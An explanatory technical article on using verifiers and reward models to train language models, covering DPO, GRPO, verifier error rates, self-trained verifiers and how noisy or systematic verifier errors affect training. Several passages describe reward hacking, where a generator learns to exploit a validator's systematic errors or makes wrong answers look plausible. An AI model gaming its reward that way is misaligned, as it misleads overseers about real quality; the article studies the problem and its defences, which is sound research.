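# Learned Verifiers and Reward Models as Training Signals for Model Self-Improvement

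## How scoring a model's outputs can train it

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers, some better than others. A developer who can tell which answers are better can train the model towards them, without anyone having to write a good answer for it to imitate. The generator is the model that writes the outputs and is being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning papers. The validator scores or ranks the outputs. It may be a second neural network, a short program, or the generator itself with a different prompt.

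Given a maths problem, for example, the generator might write eight solutions independently, and the validator scores each one. A training step then adjusts the generator's weights to make the high-scoring solutions more probable and, in some methods, the low-scoring ones less probable. The process repeats with new outputs from the updated generator, on the same prompts or new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, describes runs that pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written examples makes one or two passes.

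Whether training a model on scores of its outputs counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only a loop that repeats and runs without continuous human supervision, and it allows outside verifiers and reward models. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when the generator scores its own outputs. The wider definition is better for comparing training signals because it doesn't restrict where the score comes from. Under either definition, the hope is that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

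According to Lambert, in 2022 and 2023 the STaR and TRICE projects were already training models on reasoning that led to known correct answers. Lambert also credits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores outputs with a model of human preferences, with making ChatGPT possible. The Tülu 3 project, released in November 2024, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a check on the answer sets the reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use such training with real success, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

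### What a validator returns and what it learned from

A validator's simplest output is a single score. Developers usually build such a validator from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. The score may represent general quality or the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model returns a score for each step of the reasoning.

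Other validators compare two outputs and pick the better one. Others are language models that receive the prompt, the output and instructions for judging, then write a critique that ends with a score or a verdict. The same model can be used in several of these ways. Song and colleagues had models grade solutions in three ways: by the probability they assigned to the label "Correct", by a score from 1 to 10 given after written reasoning, and by a knockout tournament in which the better solution in each pair advanced.

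Validators also differ in what they learned from. A verifier learns from outputs labeled correct or incorrect, usually by comparison with a known answer. A preference reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, though once trained it returns a single number for each output. A self-judge is the generator itself, prompted to give a score, so it has learned nothing more about the task than the generator has. A validator's form doesn't show what it was trained on. Lambert points out that some researchers have trained pairwise reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers, which makes them look like models of human preference even though their training data contained no human preferences.

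Some validators receive a reference, meaning a known answer or solution, along with the output, and only have to check whether the two agree. Others must judge the output alone, which is harder but is the only option for problems whose answers nobody has written down.

### Four ways to use the scores

Best-of-N selection draws N outputs from the generator, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the generator. If a generator solves a given problem on 30% of tries and the verifier never errs, best-of-8 fails only when all eight tries fail, so it succeeds about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). However, each answer returned takes eight answers' worth of computation. Much of the training described below is meant to get the same quality from a single output.

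Fine-tuning on accepted samples, often called rejection sampling, trains the generator to imitate the outputs that pass, using the same loss as for human-written examples. Lambert reports that successful implementations generate 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. Accepted outputs can be those that score above a threshold, the best for each prompt, or the best overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four outputs each, taking the best output per prompt covers all five prompts, while taking the five best overall draws two from one prompt and none from another. The second rule tilts the training set towards prompts that already earn high scores. Lambert also suggests fine-tuning a second copy on randomly chosen outputs, a simple control that is easy to forget. If the copy trained on selected outputs does no better than this one, the validator contributed nothing.

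This method discards the rejected outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the model on them as well. Each training example pairs a preferred output y⁺ with a dispreferred output y⁻ for the same prompt. People chose between the two in the original work, but a validator can do so instead, for instance by pairing the highest-scoring output in a group with the lowest-scoring one.

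The derivation starts from the usual aim in RLHF: earn a high score without moving far from a frozen copy of the generator as it was before training. The best possible generator for that aim multiplies the frozen copy's probability of each output by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the generator back. Turned round, this means that the score of an output equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two outputs to the same prompt, that term cancels. So the generator's own probabilities can stand in for a reward model, and training needs only the ranked pairs. Write Δ(y) for the log-probability of output y under the generator minus its log-probability under the frozen copy. The loss for one pair is then

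loss = −log σ( β × (Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both Δ terms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the other. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1 it falls only to 0.63, and training goes on pulling the two apart, which is how a small β lets the generator drift further from where it began. The update is largest for pairs that the generator currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the generator's text degenerate.

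DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Lambert notes that in practice both often become less probable, the dispreferred one faster. The lost probability shifts to outputs that no validator has scored. In several comparisons, DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning methods, which sample new outputs during training, but it remains widely used because it is simple.

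Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of those reinforcement learning methods, and it is the one that most work on RLVR uses. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, devised it as a cheaper form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, about as large as the generator, to predict how much reward to expect, so that an output counts as good only if it beats the prediction. GRPO drops this network and uses the average score of the group instead. For a group of n outputs with scores r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of output i is

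Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Say the generator writes eight solutions and the validator accepts two, giving them 1 and the other six 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each accepted solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (The standard deviation here divides by the size of the group, as in the formula that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, writes out; dividing by seven would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

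Training then changes the weights to increase

average over i of min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of output i under the generator being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip function holds ρᵢ within a band around 1, so with ε at 0.2 an accepted solution adds nothing more to the objective once it is 20% more probable than when the generator drew it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has moved from a fixed earlier copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio token by token, but every token in a solution shares the same advantage, so a needless detour in an accepted solution is encouraged as much as the step that solved the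 problem. If one of the two accepted solutions is wrong, it still receives an advantage of +1.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If the validator had accepted only one of the eight outputs, that output would have had an advantage of +2.65. Some researchers remove the division because it favours prompts that the generator nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert sees a drawback in removing it, since a lone success on a hard problem may be exactly the kind of example worth learning from.

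When all eight scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. A generator that solves a problem on 1% of tries will fail all eight about 92% of the time. Larger groups make this less likely, though they don't help if the generator never solves the problem. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question, which would lower the chance that every output fails to 53%.

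*DeepSeekMath* also compared some of these methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on accepted samples worked better when the samples came from the current generator than when they came from the starting one, though the difference appeared only late in training. GRPO did better still. The researchers credit its ability to penalise bad outputs and grade good ones. This is plausible, but the methods also used different validators, with a plain correctness check for fine-tuning and a learned reward model for GRPO. In the main experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems).

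### How a validator's errors reach the generator

For a validator that either accepts or rejects, two numbers describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The difference between them is J:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Youden introduced this index in 1950 to summarize a diagnostic test's performance in one number, according to *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no predictions. A perfect validator has a J of 1. A validator that accepts everything has a true-positive rate of 100% but a J of 0, the same as one that decides by coin toss. A validator with a negative J accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

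When a generator is fine-tuned on the outputs a validator accepts, the quality of the training set depends on how often the validator accepts wrong outputs as well as how often it accepts correct ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, 1,000 outputs include 300 correct and 700 wrong. A validator that accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones lets through 270 correct and 140 wrong, so the training set is about 66% correct. If it accepts 60% of the wrong outputs instead, it lets through 420 of them with the same 270 correct ones, and the training set is only about 39% correct.

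Song and colleagues call the improvement from selection the generation-verification gap: the expected quality of the outputs after the validator has filtered or reweighted them, minus their expected quality as they come. In the example it is 36 percentage points with the stricter validator and 9 with the laxer one. For simple filtering, a little algebra ties the gap to J. If the generator is right with probability a and the validator accepts a share q of all outputs, then

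gap = a(1 − a)J / q

The gap has the same sign as J, so a validator with a J of zero cannot improve the training set, however many outputs it filters. The factor a(1 − a) approaches zero when the generator is almost always right or almost always wrong, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. On that measure, the stricter validator achieves about half of the possible improvement (36 out of 70 points).

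They set three conditions for improvement. First, the outputs must vary in quality, or there is nothing to select; a generator that always produces its most probable answer cannot improve this way. Second, the gap must be positive, which means that the validator's scores carry information. Third, the training step must reproduce the filtered outputs faithfully. The gain in accuracy is then at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

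The gap depends on both the model that generates solutions and the model that validates them. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the strength of the validator and shrank with the strength of the generator. They also had a range of models each score 128 of their own solutions per problem. For small or early models, such as Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every scoring method, although these models did solve some of the problems.

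J arises differently in GRPO. If the validator's errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, then a correct output earns an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and a wrong output earns one equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between these averages is J, and subtracting the group's mean reward leaves it unchanged. A validator with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% gives a difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect validator. If the false-positive rate rises to 60%, the difference falls to 0.3. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the expected difference between the advantages of correct and wrong outputs is J/σ.

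The following figures apply both calculations to the generator that is right 30% of the time, with large groups of outputs.

| Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Share of all outputs accepted | Correct among accepted | Advantage of correct over wrong (J/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 30% | 100% | 2.18 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 41% | 66% | 1.42 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 21% | 100% | 1.72 |
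| 90% | 60% | 0.3 | 69% | 39% | 0.65 |

The two validators with a J of 0.7 differ greatly when used for filtering. One rejects three in ten correct outputs but accepts no wrong ones, which makes its training set half the size of the other's but free of errors. The validators differ less when used for GRPO.

In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines where training ends up, and its size determines how fast. If J is positive and the generator produces some correct outputs at the start, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, training drifts, and if J is negative, wrong outputs take over. Even the validator in the last row would therefore eventually train the generator to produce almost no wrong outputs.

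But the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are random. Suppose instead that a validator passes any solution that opens with a particular phrase. At first the generator rarely writes the phrase, so the measured false-positive rate is tiny and J looks excellent. But each wrong solution that opens with the phrase gets a positive advantage, so the phrase becomes more common and the false-positive rate rises. The generator's outputs are then no longer like those on which J was measured. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of validator errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that whether the generator can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

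### Programs that check and models that judge

In the simplest form of RLVR, the validator is a rule checker, a program with no learned components. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The generator works through the addition and marks its final answer. The program then extracts that number, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the program runs the generator's function against a set of tests. Each problem needs its own answer or tests, prepared in advance. The check ignores everything else about the output, so a correct answer that follows a mistaken argument still earns full reward.

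Programs that check "verifiable" answers still make mistakes. A checker that compares strings of characters will reject 0.5 where the key has 1/2, and an incomplete set of tests can pass a faulty program. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers that had been rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Still, maths answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, which is safer for training the generator than accepting wrong ones. In another study from the survey, a rule checker on the MATH-500 problem set rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

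Developers accept the lower figure because a learned validator can score outputs that no program can. It can recognise an answer in an unexpected form, and it can score an explanation, a proof or an essay, for which there may be no single right text to compare with. But its judgement is only as good as its training data, and it is least reliable on outputs unlike those in that data. Training the generator produces such outputs, because it keeps moving the generator towards whatever scores well. When the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls, researchers call this reward hacking. The KL penalty in GRPO is partly a defence against this, because it keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the validator was accurate. Another defence is to keep training the validator. In one variant of its method, *DeepSeekMath* updated the reward model on the generator's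 latest outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in, before using it to score again.

That reward model also shows that the two kinds of validator can be closely related. It learned from the results of a correctness check on worked solutions, so its scores ultimately derived from known answers. Unlike the check, it returned a graded score and could score a solution without an answer key.

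## Verifiers trained on problems with known answers

Learned verifiers for mathematical reasoning go back to October 2021, when even a fine-tuned GPT-3 got most school-level word problems wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one network to write solutions and another to judge them. They had contractors write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems with worked solutions. They fine-tuned the generator on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labeled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one. The verifier started from the generator's weights and learned from these roughly 750,000 labeled solutions to output the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and chose the one the verifier scored highest.

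A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the system scored 55% on a sample of problems on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. When there were few training problems, the verifier seemed to memorise their final answers, and choosing solutions by its scores was no better than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model. Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only two passes over the data, because with more training its solutions to a problem became too similar for choosing among them to help much.

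The labels were also imperfect, since a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem up to about 400 and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. But selection left the generator unchanged, so it did not become more likely to produce such solutions.

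*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan et al., 2024) improves the generator and the verifier together. It builds on STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its correct solutions and discards the wrong ones. In each of three rounds, V-STaR's generator writes 16 solutions per problem, and a rule checker labels them. The generator is trained on the correct solutions, and the verifier on both correct and wrong ones. As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot and therefore more useful for training the verifier.

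The verifier in V-STaR learns by DPO, with a correct solution as the preferred output and a wrong solution to the same problem as the dispreferred one. If 5 of 16 solutions are correct, the problem yields 5 × 11 = 55 pairs. The score of a new solution is then simply the probability that the DPO-trained model assigns to it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data did worse: on GSM8K it stopped being useful once it had more than four candidates to choose from. (Both used a cheap form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights, so the comparison may not hold for full training.)

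With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the V-STaR verifier to choose the best of 64 solutions was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier self-training and verification methods in maths, and 4 to 12 points more accurate in code. On the programming problems, retraining the verifier each round helped more than retraining the generator.

Besides using the verifier to choose among finished answers, Hosseini and colleagues tried using it to select training data. They drew 64 programs per problem, used the tests to label each one correct or incorrect, and trained the generator's next round on the eight correct programs that the verifier ranked highest. This brought no substantial gain on the one task they tried. That is not very surprising, because the tests had already removed the wrong programs, which left little for the verifier to add.

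The verifiers in these two projects return a number and no reasons. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained verifiers, called GenRM, to answer in words. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of the token "Yes". This change alone made little difference. The improvement came from having the model write a step-by-step critique first, and then averaging the probability of "Yes" over 32 separate critiques. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, and the solution overlooks the word "each". An ordinary verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999, and GenRM gave it 0.0015. When a 9-billion-parameter GenRM chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the training critiques, using a correct reference solution that made errors easier to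 point out. Selecting critiques only by whether their verdict was right would not have been enough, since a guess is right half the time. The verifier then trained on the critiques without seeing the reference.

### Self-Trained Verification

A generator can also use a verifier's feedback to revise its work. In a verification-refinement loop, the generator writes a solution and the verifier returns a verdict with written feedback. If the verdict is negative, the generator uses the feedback to try again, until the verifier accepts a solution or the loop reaches its round limit. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that with an untrained verifier, scores rose over successive rounds but accuracy did not. The revisions made wrong solutions look more plausible without correcting them. This is reward hacking, even though the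 generator's weights stay fixed.

Their method, STV, is based on the observation that a model can often find faults it would otherwise miss in a solution when it also sees the reference solution. In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers from 1 to 2,020. Each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it, and the task is to find the value the sequence approaches. The generator, Qwen3-8B, took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010. The correct answer is 1,347, because the later of those terms enter more of the averages that follow. The untrained verifier, also Qwen3-8B, accepted 1,010. After STV training, it rejected the answer and identified the false assumption without seeing the reference solution.

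Training uses two copies of the model. Write x for the problem, s for the generator's solution, s* for the reference solution, and f₁, f₂, … for the tokens of the verifier's feedback. The student sees x and s. The teacher is the same base model with s* added to its prompt. The student writes the feedback, and training then changes its weights to reduce

average over f of Σₜ D( student(· | x, s, f₁…fₜ₋₁), teacher(· | x, s, s*, f₁…fₜ₋₁) )

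This is the general form of on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student learns from text it generates itself. D measures the difference between two probability distributions over the next token, and is usually some version of the KL divergence. Suppose the student is partway through a critique of a wrong solution and gives 80% probability to a word that endorses the next step. The teacher also has the reference as input, and gives the same word 10% because the reference departs from the solution at this step. Training lowers the student's probability for that word. A second term, optimized by reinforcement learning, rewards the student when its final verdict is right. After training, the student writes critiques without the teacher or the reference.

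The student can't learn everything the teacher does, because some of it depends on seeing the answer. *VERPO* (2026), which proposes a related method for training generators, warns that privileged evidence can also change a teacher's style, confidence or formatting, and that the student may copy these changes without getting better at the task. A verifier trained this way could confidently reject solutions for poor reasons, as happens in at least one published example of STV feedback. In a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier correctly rejected the answer, but it called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect and then gave the correct time as 140 hours.

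Wu and Raghunathan tested the method on two groups of about 150 hard maths problems: those that Qwen3-8B never solved on its own in their sampling, and those that it solved on fewer than 20% of tries. They ran 32 independent loops per problem, each of up to 20 rounds. With the STV verifier, accuracy in the final round was up to twice as high as with the untrained one. They also tried three other ways of training the verifier on the same problems:

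- Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only marginally. The reward tells the verifier whether its verdict was right, and nothing about whether it found the fault.
- Supervised fine-tuning on critiques written by the teacher gave no gain.
- A meta-verifier, which grades another verifier's critiques (an idea from DeepSeekMath-V2), had little effect. GPT-5.2 played this part and its grades served as the reward.

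The failure of supervised fine-tuning is the most informative of these, because fine-tuning used the same kind of teacher with the same references but gave the student no practice on its own text. A student that imitates finished critiques doesn't learn how to recover from a bad opening sentence of its own.

With STV, Qwen3-8B also outperformed Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size but had no verifier. On SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, the small model's final-round accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% on the hardest group of questions and from 11.4% to 42.4% on the next hardest. Qwen3-235B, about thirty times larger, reached 8.0% and 23.6% without verification. The small model's lead is less striking than it looks, because it used extra computation for up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision. It could also hardly solve these problems at the start,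 and a low starting accuracy makes a large ratio of improvement easier to reach. In a fairer test, where best-of-N selection had the same number of attempts, revision still did better, both for the original Qwen3-8B and for a version trained inside the loop.

The loop can gain from better verdicts, which stop it at the right moment, or from better feedback, which helps the generator repair its work. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the feedback. On the easier group of maths problems, untrained feedback added 5.2 percentage points over true verdicts alone, and STV feedback added another 3.2. Training therefore improved the feedback, but the gain was modest with perfect verdicts, and much of the method's advantage in ordinary use probably comes from knowing when to stop. Consistent with this, when the trained and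 untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the proportion of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times higher with the trained verifier.

A verifier can be smaller than the generator it checks. After STV training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well as the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier, and a 4-billion-parameter model came close to the trained 8-billion-parameter one.

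### Training the generator inside the loop

In the experiments so far, STV changed only the verifier. Verifier-in-the-loop training, or ViL, keeps the trained verifier fixed and updates the generator. In each training episode, the generator writes a solution and revises it over several rounds, with feedback from the verifier in each round. Then a rule checker compares the last solution with the known answer, and the result is the reward.

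The generator's reward in ViL therefore still depends on matching the known answer, as in ordinary RLVR, and the verifier supplies only feedback. This matters for reward hacking because a wrong solution gets no reward even if it fools the verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution early, the generator also loses its chance to correct it.

Wu and Raghunathan began with a Qwen3-8B model that had already gone through ordinary RLVR until its accuracy stopped rising. As one would expect, ViL made the model better at using feedback, but it also improved the model's first attempts, made without a verifier. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder group of maths problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the other group. Continuing the ordinary training for the same amount of computation produced none of this improvement.

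It is less clear why practice at revising should improve a first attempt. One possible reason is that feedback makes some problems useful for training again. In group-based methods such as GRPO, a generator learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, and feedback lets some of the later attempts succeed. If this is the reason, much of the benefit should remain with a worse verifier, and an ablation suggests that it does. The accuracies below are averages over the two groups.

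| How the generator trained after ordinary RLVR had stalled | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, checking its own solutions | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the opening of a reference solution in its prompt | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with the STV verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On first attempts, the generator gained 7.5 percentage points with the STV-trained verifier and 6.1 points when it checked its own solutions, with no STV training and no reference solutions. Most of the gain therefore came from the loop itself. The trained verifier helped more when it was also used at test time, where its better feedback added up over the rounds. Its lead was 3.9 points after round 20, compared with 1.4 on first attempts.

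In the self-checking version, neither the generator nor the verifier saw worked solutions, but known final answers still set the reward, so the model didn't improve on its own judgement alone. Wu and Raghunathan describe this version as using no oracle anywhere, which is true only of the worked solutions. Final answers are much easier to obtain than full solutions, and they were nearly enough for the generator's first attempts.

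### Learning to solve problems by judging solutions

A generator that improves by acting on feedback might also improve by learning to give it. Earlier work on verifiers gives mixed evidence. The DPO-trained verifier in V-STaR became worse at writing solutions after a few updates, even as its ranking of them improved, but Zhang and colleagues found that adding written critiques to a generator's training data made its solutions better. The form of the verifier may explain the difference. DPO turns the probability of a solution into its score, and so interferes directly with what the model writes, whereas a written verdict is separate text.

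Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trained solving and self-checking in a single reinforcement learning process. Chen, Wang and colleagues (February 2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, also tested training without a reward for solving. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for 1,000 steps, once with a reward for solving maths problems and once with a reward only for judging solutions. In the judging variant, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a rule-based checker labeled them. The model then judged whether a given solution was correct and earned a reward when its judgment matched the label. A third variant alternated between phases of solving and judging.

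The table gives averages over six sets of maths problems.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Accuracy, alternating | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

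Models rewarded only for judging solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, with much shorter answers. Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to judge detects when its reasoning has gone wrong and uses fewer words on checks that change nothing. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions, then had the models continue. Training to judge clearly improved how often a model recovered from the mistakes, while training to solve barely helped.

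Training to solve problems, the usual method, improved the smallest model only slightly, so it was easy to match. Scored by the majority answer among many samples, the untrained model got 52.2% on MATH-500, the one trained to solve got 54.2%, and the one trained to judge got 55.2%. For the largest model, the two kinds of training differed more on some individual tests than on average. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the model trained to solve scored 18.1% and the one trained to judge scored 11.7%, but the one trained to judge did better on the 2024 problems.

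Chen and colleagues also claim that the effect runs in only one direction, so learning to solve problems does not improve judging. Their evidence is strong at 1.5 billion parameters and weak at 7 billion. They had each model judge solutions written by a different model. The smallest was right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after training to solve, and 62.3% after training to judge. For the largest, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so learning to solve helped almost as much as learning to judge. They tested only maths problems and no models above 7 billion parameters, so whether the asymmetry exists in larger models is an open question.

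The training still needed outside labels, because the rule checker had to mark every solution that the model judged. Chen and colleagues also used these labels to select the training data, discarding problems on which every attempt had failed and keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Without that balance, a model that nearly always fails could get most of the reward by rejecting every solution. The method needed the same answer key as ordinary RLVR, but no worked solutions or human judgements of the reasoning.

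## What a verifier's mistakes do to training

In the experiments described so far, a rule checker with known answers set the generator's reward. To study the effects of wrong rewards, researchers can corrupt such a checker on purpose. They still have the true verdicts, so they can track the reward and the real accuracy separately. The corrupted checker is also independent of the generator, so any damage comes from the checker's errors and not from a model grading its own work too generously.

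*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the output is correct, from systematic errors, which also depend on something else, such as the output's format or a particular word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the generator can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

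### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions about J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows its accuracy after two passes over about 10,000 training problems, averaged over five runs.

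| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy follows J, and it hardly changed when J was zero. The near-total loss of accuracy at J = −0.1 is more surprising, since the verifier was only slightly worse than a coin toss. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer outputs, some of which hit the length limit and automatically receive no reward. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

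With J at 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula J/σ, which gives the advantage of correct outputs over wrong ones, accounts for this. At 12.8% accuracy, the lenient verifier accepts about 74% of all outputs and the strict one about 4%, so σ is 0.44 and 0.19 respectively. This advantage is therefore about 0.68 with the lenient verifier and 1.56 with the strict one.

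In the theory, random errors only slow training down as long as J is positive, and halving J roughly doubles the number of steps. The experiment ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it couldn't confirm that they eventually catch up. It also used no KL penalty, and with one the same theory predicts a permanent loss, because training settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull back towards the original generator. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi summarise, did use a penalty, along with a fixed training budget, and random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from leaving out GRPO's clipping, since restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

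Some generators tolerate far more noise than expected. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 problem set, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

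It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups of outputs or single ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, scoring each program by the share of unit tests it passed. With correct scores, training raised the model's validation score from 0.49 to 0.89. They then reversed the results for an entire group at a time. The final score stayed within 1 point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and fell much further at 40%. The paper's title overstates these results, since there were only 90 validation problems and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

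When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual outputs instead, a 10% noise rate lowered the best checkpoint's score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 when they reversed whole groups. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability p below 0.5, the average update keeps its direction but has 1 − 2p of its normal strength. If all eight outputs are wrong, reversing the group changes nothing, because they still share one reward. Reversing a single output in that group makes one failure look like a success, with an advantage of +2.65.

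### Systematic errors that the generator cannot exploit

A verifier can make systematic errors without giving the generator anything to learn from them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the test suites passed some faulty programs. The loose tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Each suite probably had different gaps, so a trick that worked on one problem earned no reward on the next.

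Wrong answer keys do more damage. Zhu and Kang, also in the survey, replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the generator itself had produced. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with a correct key when 10% of the answers were replaced, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. About 16% of the replacement answers turned out to be right, which may help explain why the second loss was smaller than one would expect from an entirely wrong key.

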